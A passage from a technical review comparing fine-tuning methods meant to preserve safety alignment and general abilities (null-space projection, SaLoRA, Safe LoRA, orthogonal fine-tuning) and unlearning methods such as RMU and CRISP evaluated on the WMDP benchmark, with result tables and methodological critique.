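| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

NSPO improved safety almost as much as W-DOOR without the severe loss of mathematical ability. On Llama 3 8B, it again preserved mathematical ability, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

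An ablation supports the role of the projection. Without a projection or KL penalty, the same reinforcement learning made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the KL penalty protected those abilities but made the safety training much less effective.

Niu and colleagues also plotted how far the models had moved. NSPO changed the weights more than either of the other versions, but it moved hidden states on general prompts only about as much as training with the KL penalty. Similarly, LDIFS models ended further from the original in weights than L2-SP models but closer in features. The evidence for NSPO is weaker, because the plots compress thousands of dimensions into two and can distort distances. The plots also show that NSPO did move hidden states on general prompts, so its protection was approximate.

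None of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison tests over-refusal. A classifier that rewards safe answers may also reward unnecessary refusals, and a projection built from mathematics, code and common-sense questions might not prevent them.

### What the other safety methods project

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, restrict what an adapter can write instead of which inputs it can respond to. They collect a layer's outputs WX on about 300 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and take the leading directions of those outputs as the columns of U. The adapter's contribution is then

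(I − UUᵀ)BAx

which has no component along any column of U. For a given input, the layer's output along those directions stays the same, even if the input is unfamiliar. Null-space projection fixes the whole output but only on protected inputs, whereas SaLoRA fixes part of the output on every input.

However, SaLoRA's guarantee does not extend to later layers, which can turn the permitted changes into changes along protected directions, as with RefusalGuard. Null-space projection avoids this on protected prompts because the next layer receives exactly the same input as before.

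Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict the update itself. Both compute

V = W_aligned − W_base

where W_aligned comes from the chat model and W_base from the same model before safety and instruction training. Safe LoRA waits until ordinary LoRA training has finished, then projects a layer's update onto the subspace defined by V if the update and its projection are not similar enough. AsFT adds a penalty during training on the part of the update that points away from V.

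Safe LoRA and AsFT keep updates within the directions of earlier safety training, whereas GuardSpace keeps updates away from the directions that harmful prompts use. Suppose V, the direction of safety training, points along (1, 0) and the new update is (1, 2). Projecting onto V keeps (1, 0), while protecting V from change would keep (0, 2). Li and colleagues point out that the projection requires access to the base model. V also contains everything else the model learned between the base and safety-trained versions, such as how to follow instructions. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks the parts of an update that fit the safety subspace poorly, instead of removing them.

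Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, proposed training weights in different coordinates. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects a layer's inputs H on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals, and uses the eigenvectors of HHᵀ as the columns of a matrix U. It then trains W̃ = WU instead of the weight matrix W. The layer's output is W̃(Uᵀx), so each entry of W̃ connects the input's component along one eigenvector to one output coordinate. WSR-Tune freezes the 10% of entries to which the loss on safety data is most sensitive and trains the rest.

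WSR-Tune freezes individual entries, so it can protect a direction for one output number and leave it free for another. Freezing every entry for the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues would impose the null-space condition. Freezing only some of them gives the update more freedom to fit the task but doesn't guarantee that the outputs on protected inputs stay the same.

Kim and colleagues tested several of these methods on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with GSM8K. Attack success is an average over direct harmful requests and three kinds of disguised ones.

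| Training | Attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Full, important weights frozen | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| LoRA | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.3% | 31.1% |
| SaLoRA | 30.8% | 38.7% |
| AsFT | 5.3% | 19.7% |
| WSR-Tune with LoRA | 7.4% | 33.5% |

AsFT was the safest but learned much less mathematics than plain LoRA. SaLoRA learned the task well but was less safe than LoRA with no protection. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce SaLoRA and found it consistently worse than the other methods they compared. Li and colleagues had reported that SaLoRA beat other adapters on safety, so its benefit may depend on their training setup.

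Changing the coordinates seems to have helped WSR-Tune only a little here, because freezing important weights in the original coordinates achieved most of the same safety gain with slightly better accuracy. The advantage was larger in a separate experiment on another safety-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, where attack success was 34.0% after freezing 10% of the original weights and 14.7% with WSR-Tune.

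Freezing more entries made surprisingly little difference. Attack success was 6.8% with 1% of the entries frozen and 5.1% with 50% frozen. A few entries may account for most of the safety behaviour, or the change of coordinates may have an effect by itself, because Adam takes different steps in different coordinates. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish these explanations, but the reported tests start at 1%.

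The new coordinates also only partly separate safety from the task. On held-out examples, the protected entries accounted for 53% of the squared size of hidden states on safety prompts and 36% on mathematics problems. In the original coordinates, the figures were 32% and 29%. Other researchers question whether a distinct safety subspace exists.

### Measuring safety and capability together

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that many comparisons of this kind use arbitrary training settings. Developers normally choose settings that make the model good at its task, so they recommend doing this before comparing safety. They fine-tuned four models with several LoRA settings for up to five passes through the data and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts.

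Some models gave meaningless answers to those prompts. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the classifier used to judge safety, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although the actual problem was that the model had lost the ability to answer properly.

For plain LoRA, Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected the most accurate version of each model. For Safe LoRA, they selected both the most accurate and the safest. Each cell shows task accuracy followed by the share of harmful answers:

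| Model and task | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen 8B, science reasoning | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |
| Qwen 4B, ARC | 86.9% / 48.7% | 85.9% / 5.8% | 84.8% / 4.5% |

On Llama, Safe LoRA could halve the share of harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy, or reduce it slightly further while lowering accuracy by 19 points. It improved both safety and accuracy for GSM8K on the smaller Qwen model, but worsened both for science reasoning on the larger one. The large improvement on ARC is partly due to more coherent answers, so it overstates the gain in safety.

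The results also depended on the safety test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on another set of harmful prompts. Stopping training at a different point could also change the result, because harmful answers tended to become more common in the first one or two passes through the data and less common later.

AsFT's performance relative to LoRA can depend heavily on the training setup. On the same model and mathematics dataset, AsFT scored 2.2 points above LoRA in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 16.5 points below it in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different amounts of data, learning rates and adapter sizes. Neither result is enough to tell how much AsFT reduces learning in general.

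Incoherent answers could also distort the measures of safety. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a listed refusal phrase, so a meaningless answer would count as harmful. WSR-Tune still had a favourable trade-off when they repeated the evaluation with a language model as judge. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier. Two of their three tasks require only a short label as an answer, and that kind of training made the Qwen models incoherent.

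GuardSpace's ablation is more convincing than its comparison with AsFT. The model reached 28.0% accuracy on GSM8K with the projection and 28.6% without it, but the harmful score differed by 48 points. The projection is therefore unlikely to have improved safety just by changing how much the model learned.

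## What does orthogonal fine-tuning preserve?

Unlike null-space projection, which fixes a layer's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) doesn't require choosing inputs. It rotates all of a layer's neurons together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Its developers say that this prevents forgetting, but the rotation can still change what the layer outputs for a given input.

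### One rotation for the whole layer

A neuron here is one row of a layer's weight matrix, meaning the weights that produce one output number. OFT freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns a square matrix R:

h = W₀Rx

R is orthogonal (RᵀR = I), so multiplying a vector by R can rotate or reflect it but cannot change its length. R acts on the input side of the weights, so the layer rotates its input and then applies its original weights, which is equivalent to replacing each neuron w with Rᵀw. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes neurons as columns, so R appears to the left of W₀ in its formula but still acts on the input.

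For any two neurons,

(Rᵀwᵢ) · (Rᵀwⱼ) = wᵢᵀRRᵀwⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ

Lengths and angles depend only on these dot products, so neither can change.

The layer's singular values also stay the same. Any weight matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions. The layer maps each input direction to the corresponding output direction and scales it by a singular value on the diagonal of Σ. OFT turns the matrix into UΣ(RᵀV)ᵀ, which changes the input directions but keeps the output directions and singular values.

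Hyperspherical energy measures how tightly a layer's neurons crowd together. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, define it as

HE(W) = Σ_{i≠j} 1 / ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖

where ŵ is a neuron scaled to length 1. Two perpendicular neurons are √2 apart, and the sum counts the pair twice, so their energy is 1.41. If they are only 10 degrees apart, it is 11.5. OFT leaves the energy unchanged because

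‖Rᵀŵᵢ − Rᵀŵⱼ‖ = ‖Rᵀ(ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ)‖ = ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖

The argument for preserving this quantity is that neurons that point in similar directions are redundant, and that the angles between neurons may encode some of a model's knowledge.

### Keeping R orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step on R would break the condition RᵀR = I. OFT therefore trains a different matrix Q, with Qᵀ = −Q, and computes R by the Cayley transform:

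R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

R is orthogonal for every such Q. In two dimensions, Q has a single free number q, and R rotates by 2 arctan q. Training starts at q = 0, which gives no rotation. At q = 1, the rotation is 90 degrees.

A full rotation has too many trainable parameters to be practical. For inputs of length 4,096, Q has about 8.4 million, compared with 131,072 for a rank-16 LoRA adapter on a square matrix of that size. OFT reduces the number by splitting the coordinates into blocks and rotating each block separately. With blocks of 32, it trains 63,488 parameters, but the rotation can no longer mix coordinates from different blocks.

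Butterfly factorization restores the mixing by multiplying several sparse orthogonal matrices, each of which combines different small groups of coordinates. With eight coordinates, three matrices that each mix pairs are enough for every coordinate to affect every other.

Householder reflections are another way to build R. For a unit vector u, the matrix I − 2uuᵀ reverses an input's component along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. *HOFT* (Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues, 2025) multiplies several reflections together, starting with identical pairs that cancel out so that training begins from the original model. A product of r reflections changes the weights by a matrix of rank at most r, as LoRA does. It also leaves the layer's output unchanged for any input perpendicular to all r vectors. This resembles null-space projection, but the vectors are learned to suit the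 task, so the inputs worth protecting may not be perpendicular to them.

The original OFT was slow because it multiplied W₀ by R at every training step. For n neurons with d weights each, that multiplication takes on the order of nd² operations. The 2025 version rotates the input vector first and then applies W₀, which gives the same output in on the order of nd + d² operations. It also replaces the inverse in the Cayley transform with a short sum, I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵏ, so R is only approximately orthogonal. The infinite sum converges when Q is small, which in two dimensions means a rotation of less than 90 degrees.

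The new version of OFT trained Qwen2.5-7B three times as fast as the old one and used a third of the memory. The paper's abstract reports a speedup of up to ten times. LoRA was faster than OFT at full precision, taking 12 minutes to train Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, compared with 15 minutes for OFT. OFT was slightly faster when the frozen weights were compressed to four bits, taking 12 hours 28 minutes to train a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 12 hours 52 minutes for LoRA.

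### What a rotation can change

Suppose a layer has two neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so W₀ is the identity matrix and the input (1, 0) produces the output (1, 0). If R rotates by 90 degrees, the same input produces (0, 1). The neurons still have length 1 and are perpendicular, the energy is still 1.41, and both singular values are still 1, but the response has moved from the first output coordinate to the second. If the first coordinate had represented French text and the second a harmful request, the next layer would now process French text as a harmful request, unless it had changed to match.

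OFT does not generally preserve relations among hidden states either. Suppose the neurons are (3, 0) and (0, 1). The input (1, 0) originally produces (3, 0), but after the same rotation it produces (0, 1), which is a third as long. The angle between the outputs for (1, 0) and (1, 1) grows from 18 to 72 degrees.

Rotating on the output side would instead keep the lengths of all outputs and the angles between them, but it could change the relations among the neurons. In the second example, a 45-degree rotation of the outputs leaves the perpendicular neurons about 37 degrees apart and raises their energy from 1.41 to 3.16. The singular values remain 3 and 1.

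| Where the rotation acts | Neuron lengths and angles | Singular values | Output lengths and angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input side, as in OFT | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Output side | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Both sides | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |

Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*. They train models from scratch with rotations on both sides, and describe OFT as the special case that preserves energy as well as singular values. In HOFT, Moreno Arcas and colleagues also rotate both sides, because a single rotation cannot reach every matrix with the same singular values. The 45-degree example shows that equal singular values do not guarantee equal energy, although Moreno Arcas and colleagues treat them as if they did.

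The output changes by W₀(R − I)x, so the size of the change depends on how far R rotates. In the identity example, a 10-degree rotation would lower the first coordinate only from 1 to 0.98 and raise the second from 0 to 0.17. Orthogonality alone does not limit this change, so plain OFT puts no useful bound on how far any particular feature drifts. A variant called COFT limits the drift by keeping R close to the identity.

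### Evidence that OFT reduces forgetting

Any sufficiently small update may cause little forgetting, so a fair test compares orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) with an equally small non-orthogonal update. Most of the evidence lacks either that comparison or a measure of retention.

Qiu and Liu's group compared OFT with LoRA adapters that had about twice as many trainable parameters, but mostly tested the models only on the new task. One of their results may reflect retention. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 36.6% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a competition mathematics benchmark. After training on mathematical reasoning with compressed weights, it solved 37.6% with OFT and 19.7% with LoRA. Qiu and colleagues suggest that OFT preserved the model's reasoning better. They also report that LoRA training on compressed models was prone to instability, so LoRA's lower score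 may reflect poor training settings instead.

Studies in this field often control settings poorly. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduced such methods. Only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate separately, on validation data, from at least three options.

The HOFT experiments did match the number of trainable parameters. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 87.4% with HOFT, 87.0% with LoRA and 87.1% with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the lengths and directions of neurons separately. On Qwen2.5-7B, HOFT scored slightly lower than both. All these scores are for the tasks the models were learning, so they are not evidence about retention.

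Yang and colleagues measured both learning and retention in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO raised hyperspherical energy in the layers they examined, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it. They concluded that DPO crowds neurons together and that this contributes to forgetting.

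Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization (RoPO) adds a learned rotation to DPO. It builds this rotation from two Householder reflections and a series of rotations that each act on two coordinates. The length of each neuron remains trainable, so RoPO preserves the angles between neurons and their hyperspherical energy, but not necessarily the singular values. It changes only the query and value matrices in the attention blocks and trains 0.015% as many parameters as full training.

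To measure forgetting, they first trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of common-sense questions, then trained it to follow instructions. The new-task figure is the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the old-task figure is its average accuracy on the eight sets. IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss function.

| Training | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions only | 3.4% | 85.0% |
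| DPO | 11.6% | 83.8% |
| IPO | 7.6% | 85.1% |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| RoPO | 13.7% | 85.4% |

RoPO learned the new task best, but it beat LoRA by only 0.4 points on the old ones. LoRA kept old-task accuracy at 85.0% without constraining angles, so most of RoPO's retention advantage over DPO could come from making a small update. In a separate experiment with preference training on mathematics, accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 58.9% to 58.7% after RoPO, 58.2% after DPO with LoRA and 57.2% after DPO.

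Yang and colleagues do not list the size of the LoRA adapter beside these results, so the comparison may not be equal. When they replaced the rotation with DoRA, which lets the angles change, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 13.7% to 11.2%. This suggests the rotation helped the model learn, but they report no retention scores for the DoRA version.

### A comparison with equally small updates

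In the most direct test, Li and colleagues compared OFT and HRA (an earlier method based on Householder reflections) with LoRA and three of its variants. They gave all six methods roughly the same number of trainable parameters, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and ran each with three random seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, and an image generator on pictures of particular objects. For the language models, they measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text.

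LoRA caused the least forgetting on average in nine of the 12 settings. OFT caused the least on Llama with the largest adapters, so it can preserve more than LoRA, but not consistently. DoRA usually scored higher than LoRA on the new task and caused somewhat more forgetting. PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the layer's largest singular components, often caused more forgetting than LoRA.

The methods without an orthogonality constraint barely changed the quantities that OFT preserves. With the largest adapters, average hyperspherical energy changed by less than 0.01% in every model. The singular values changed more, but this was still a small part of the total change in the weights. On Llama, the change in singular values was 3% to 4% of the size of the weight change for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and about 11% for MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular components.

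Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a small update in a random direction changes a matrix's singular values very little. Suppose an update E is added to a matrix with m rows and n columns. To a first approximation, the i-th singular value changes by uᵢᵀEvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding output and input directions. There are only min(m, n) of these numbers, while E has mn independent entries. If E points in a random direction, the typical change in the singular values is about 1/√max(m, n) of the size of the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is 1.6%.

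They also restored the original singular values in the fine-tuned models while keeping the new singular vectors. With the largest adapters, scores changed by no more than one percentage point. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that restoring singular values had a negligible effect both on the trained task and outside it. OFT therefore prevents a change in singular values that ordinary fine-tuning hardly makes.

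Evidence from pre-training also gives little reason to expect a general benefit from orthogonality. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter constraint that forces neurons to be perpendicular to one another. Applying it throughout a network did not reliably improve on controlling each neuron's length separately from its direction. They warn that results for one kind of orthogonality do not carry over to another.

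Hu and colleagues also tested PSOFT, a fine-tuning method closer to OFT that learns an orthogonal transformation within a chosen subspace of the weights. PSOFT averaged 80.55% on the new task, compared with 80.95% for an unconstrained transformation of the same subspace. They did not measure retention in this test.

### Does ordinary post-training rotate the weights?

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, argue that post-training, the training that turns a base model into a chat or reasoning model, already resembles an orthogonal transformation. They first reported the finding in 2025. For a base matrix UΣVᵀ, they approximate the trained matrix as

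W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Here Q is an orthogonal matrix shared by both sides, and α is a single number that rescales all the singular values. OFT instead rotates only the input directions.

They tested the idea on two models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one trained to follow instructions and one to produce long chains of reasoning. In the attention matrices, they first restored the original V while keeping the new U and Σ. They then computed Q from U alone and applied it to the original V.

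| Model and change | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction model, unchanged | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Instruction model, original V | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction model, original V rotated by Q | 84.5% | 41.3% |
| Reasoning model, unchanged | 62.9% | 25.0% |
| Reasoning model, original V | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning model, original V rotated by Q | 61.5% | 29.0% |

He and Cao interpret the collapse and recovery as evidence that the shared rotation encodes what the model learned in post-training and keeps its earlier knowledge coherent. But the same pattern could appear even if training had changed nothing. For example, the identity matrix has equal singular values, so any set of perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors, provided U and V match. The decomposition might give U = V = I before training and U = V = Q afterwards, where Q is a 90-degree rotation. Both describe the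 identity matrix, because QQᵀ = I. If we then put the original V back, we get the matrix Q, which rotates inputs instead of leaving them unchanged. Rotating V by Q restores the identity matrix.

Real weight matrices have many singular values that are close together, and a tiny update can rotate their singular vectors a long way without changing the layer much. Consistent with this, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that fine-tuning turned the leading singular vectors by about 25 to 30 degrees and those with the smallest singular values by nearly 90.

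He and Cao compared the base model with a separately pre-trained one and found no shared rotation, so their test does not find one between every pair of matrices. But those two models were much further apart than a model and its fine-tuned version. A better control would add a random update of the same size as the real one to the base model and repeat the test. He and Cao also did not compare post-training with OFT, so their results don't show whether constraining the rotation would reduce forgetting.

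### Restricting rotation instead

If forgetting comes from changes in the layer's strongest connections, OFT doesn't constrain the changes that cause it. Li and colleagues divided each fine-tuned matrix into components with large, medium and small original singular values, then restored one group at a time. Restoring the group with the largest values reduced forgetting most for all six fine-tuning methods they tested, including OFT and HRA.

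*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that protects those components directly. It takes the k output directions U_k and k input directions V_k with the largest singular values, and adds a penalty to full fine-tuning:

λ‖U_kᵀ(W − W₀)V_k‖²_F

This penalises changes in how the layer maps its strongest input directions to its strongest output directions, and leaves everything else free to change. With k at its maximum, the penalty becomes the squared distance from the original weights, as in L2-SP. The experiments used k = 768 and took 6% more computing time than fine-tuning without the penalty.

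The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured its average score on six tests of other abilities. The average was 54.1 before training, 52.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 53.4 after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty also raised the average on mathematics, from 37.8 with ordinary fine-tuning to 39.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning improved the average on other abilities, and adding the penalty barely changed it.

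The gain on Qwen was also uneven. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty raised instruction-following from 54.5 to 58.3 and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 64.6 to 68.2, but scores on three of the other four tests fell slightly. Zhou and Xie had found no benefit from protecting the most amplified input directions for preserving translation, so large singular values may help identify which directions to protect for only some abilities.

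## Can fine-tuning remove one capability and keep the rest?

Developers sometimes need to remove an ability from a finished model, such as answering expert questions about dangerous viruses. Training a new model without the relevant data would be the cleanest solution, but it is usually too expensive. Most methods instead fine-tune the existing model to remove the ability. Researchers call this unlearning. It uses the same controls as before, but training now deliberately changes hidden states on examples of the unwanted ability (the forget set) while keeping them close to their original values on other examples (the retain set).

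### RMU: one push and one anchor

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the standard benchmark and the best-known method. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. A successful method should bring a model close to that level on WMDP and leave its score unchanged on MMLU, which covers 57 ordinary subjects.

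The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its loss as L_forget + αL_retain, where

L_forget = average over forget texts of Σₜ ‖h_new,ₜ − c u‖²
L_retain = average over retain texts of Σₜ ‖h_new,ₜ − h_old,ₜ‖²

The sums run over tokens, u is a random unit vector and c scales it. The first loss pulls the hidden states of all tokens in the forget set towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers can't retrieve the answer from them. The second loss is an ordinary anchor on the whole hidden state.

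The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a method similar to RMU that adds c u to the original hidden state instead of replacing it. With a fixed vector, the average WMDP score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new vector at every step, the pushes cancelled out and the score fell only to 53.1%.

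RMU trains only early layers, so the disturbance passes through many later layers. It is less stable when applied to deeper layers, so a variant called Adaptive RMU scales c to the length of the hidden states. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, also found that early intervention worked best. They steered cybersecurity latents at six of the 26 layers in a small Gemma model, and the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell most at layer 3. This test measured only forgetting, so a different layer may better preserve other abilities.

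RMU's success also depends on tuning. Atil and colleagues found that it worked on Mistral-7B but barely changed a combined score for forgetting and MMLU on three other models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Another group, whose results appear below, used RMU to halve Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP biology. The best α varied a lot between models and datasets in Atil and colleagues' experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

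The method works better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. When Atil and colleagues tried an RMU-like loss on toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%. The direction that separated toxic from harmless text changed from layer to layer, and the cosine similarities between layers were mostly below 0.5. They switched to a loss that pushed the activations' projection onto each layer's own toxicity direction towards zero. Applying it at nine layers reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%.

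### CRISP: suppressing chosen latents

RMU replaces the whole hidden state on the forget set, including the parts that encode grammar or harmless biology. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead suppresses only some SAE latents. It first selects latents that fire on many more tokens in the forget set than in the retain set, then narrows these to the ones whose total activation is also much higher on the forget set.

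They then train a LoRA adapter with three losses:

- The unlearning loss is the average activation of the chosen latents on the forget set, plus a small multiple of the average activation of all latents.
- The retention loss is the same whole-state anchor as in RMU, applied at several layers.
- The coherence loss anchors the last layer's hidden states on 20 harmless sentences about the subject, to keep the model fluent there.

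The biology forget set contains abstracts on expert-level virology, and the retain set contains abstracts on general biology. "Ordinary biology" in the table means accuracy on school and college biology questions from MMLU. A language model graded fluency from 0 to 2 on text about general and target-specific biological concepts.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
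|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

On Llama, RMU lowered the MMLU score by less than 2 points but the score on ordinary biology by 9. CRISP removed more of the targeted knowledge and lowered the ordinary biology score by only 2.7 points. On Gemma, CRISP removed slightly less of the targeted knowledge than RMU but preserved much more of the rest. Neither method preserved the models' original fluency.

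For cybersecurity, CRISP's advantage was mainly in fluency. RMU preserved Llama's MMLU score better, at 61.2% compared with CRISP's 58.9%. The scores on ordinary computer science differed by only a point or two. They are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 questions, so these differences are too small to mean much.

CRISP lowers the activations of latents that an SAE can identify, so it has the same weakness as BLOCK-EM. The knowledge could remain in directions outside the chosen set.

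### SRMU: perturbing chosen dimensions

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, make the push itself selective without using an SAE. Their method, SRMU, gives each coordinate of the hidden state an importance score. Let v_f be the coordinate's average activation on the forget set and v_r its average on the retain set. The version that worked best computes

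I = log(1 + v_f / v_r)

and divides every score by the largest one. Suppose three coordinates have average activations of 4, 4 and 1 on the forget set and 1, 4 and 4 on the retain set. Their scores are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. A coordinate that both sets use equally therefore still gets a substantial push.

SRMU replaces RMU's target c u with c V⊙I, where each entry of V is randomly +1 or −1 and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. This gives unimportant coordinates a target close to zero rather than their original value. In practice, this pull towards zero seems weak. When Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero, scores on both WMDP and MMLU hardly changed.

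The SRMU experiments used Zephyr-7B and two kinds of retain set. The low-overlap set was general Wikipedia text. The high-overlap set came from the same field as the forget set, and the two shared 21% of their words in biology and 28% in cybersecurity. WMDP scores are averages over the two fields.

| Method | WMDP, low overlap | MMLU, low overlap | WMDP, high overlap | MMLU, high overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
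| Original model | 54.7% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 28.4% | 56.9% | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0% | 55.0% | 43.5% | 51.2% |
| SRMU | 27.2% | 57.1% | 37.7% | 52.5% |

With low overlap, SRMU was only slightly better than RMU. With high overlap, RMU removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, while SRMU removed 57%. Both methods lowered the model's MMLU score by at least 6 points, so SRMU reduced the trade-off without eliminating it.

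Switching to the high-overlap retain set also removed general text, which could by itself explain some of the loss on MMLU. Shared words are an indirect measure of shared representations. A cleaner experiment would vary the overlap between hidden states and hold everything else constant.

The importance scores seem to help. Without them, in the low-overlap setting, WMDP accuracy fell further, to 25.0%, but MMLU also fell, to 51.7%. That version also pushed every coordinate at full strength, so the larger push may explain part of the MMLU drop. The choice of +1 and −1 entries mattered less, since random entries between 0 and 1 gave almost the same results as full SRMU.

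### Limiting where the update can act

The methods described so far protect the retain set by keeping the whole hidden state close to its original value on that data. Other methods also restrict the weight update, to limit how training on the forget set can affect anything else.

Wang and colleagues build theirs from SAE latents. They take the latents that respond most strongly to the forget set, among those that favour it over the retain set, and use their directions to span a "relevant" subspace. The latents that respond least to the forget set span an "irrelevant" one. The method then changes RMU in two ways. It draws the random target from the irrelevant subspace, and it adds the penalty

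λ Σ ‖(I − UUᵀ)(W − W₀)‖²

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the relevant subspace, and the sum runs over the trained weight matrices. These matrices read the hidden state at the start of each feed-forward block, so the penalty discourages the update from responding to anything outside the relevant directions.

The results on Gemma 2 2B, with cybersecurity as the subject to remove, were:

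| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SAE-guided projection | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

The improvement in forgetting is smaller than the difference in scores, because RMU scored 2 points above chance and the new method scored 1 point below it, and a score below chance doesn't show that the model has forgotten more. The clearer benefit is in mathematics, where the new method lost 1.7 points and RMU lost 4. Steering a single cybersecurity latent in the finished model was far worse, reducing WMDP to 29.9% but also MMLU to 35.8% and the other two scores to zero.

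Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is not guaranteed to preserve unrelated abilities. The two subspaces also need not be perpendicular, because latents with different labels can have overlapping directions.

ReGLU, from Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, restricts what a LoRA adapter can write. They run a small sample of retain text through each layer and find the directions along which the layer's outputs W₀x are largest. With these directions as the columns of P, they penalise

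‖BᵀP‖²_F

If the penalty reaches zero, the adapter cannot change the output along any protected direction, as in SaLoRA, but it can still change the output in other directions. For example, if the original output is (3, 0) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the adapter can change the output to (3, 2). The output on retain text stays the same only if BAx is zero for that text.

The starting point of the adapter addresses this more directly. Xiao and colleagues compute the matrices C_f and C_r, the averages of hhᵀ over the layer's outputs h on forget and retain text. They then take the leading eigenvectors of

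(1 − β)C_f − βC_r

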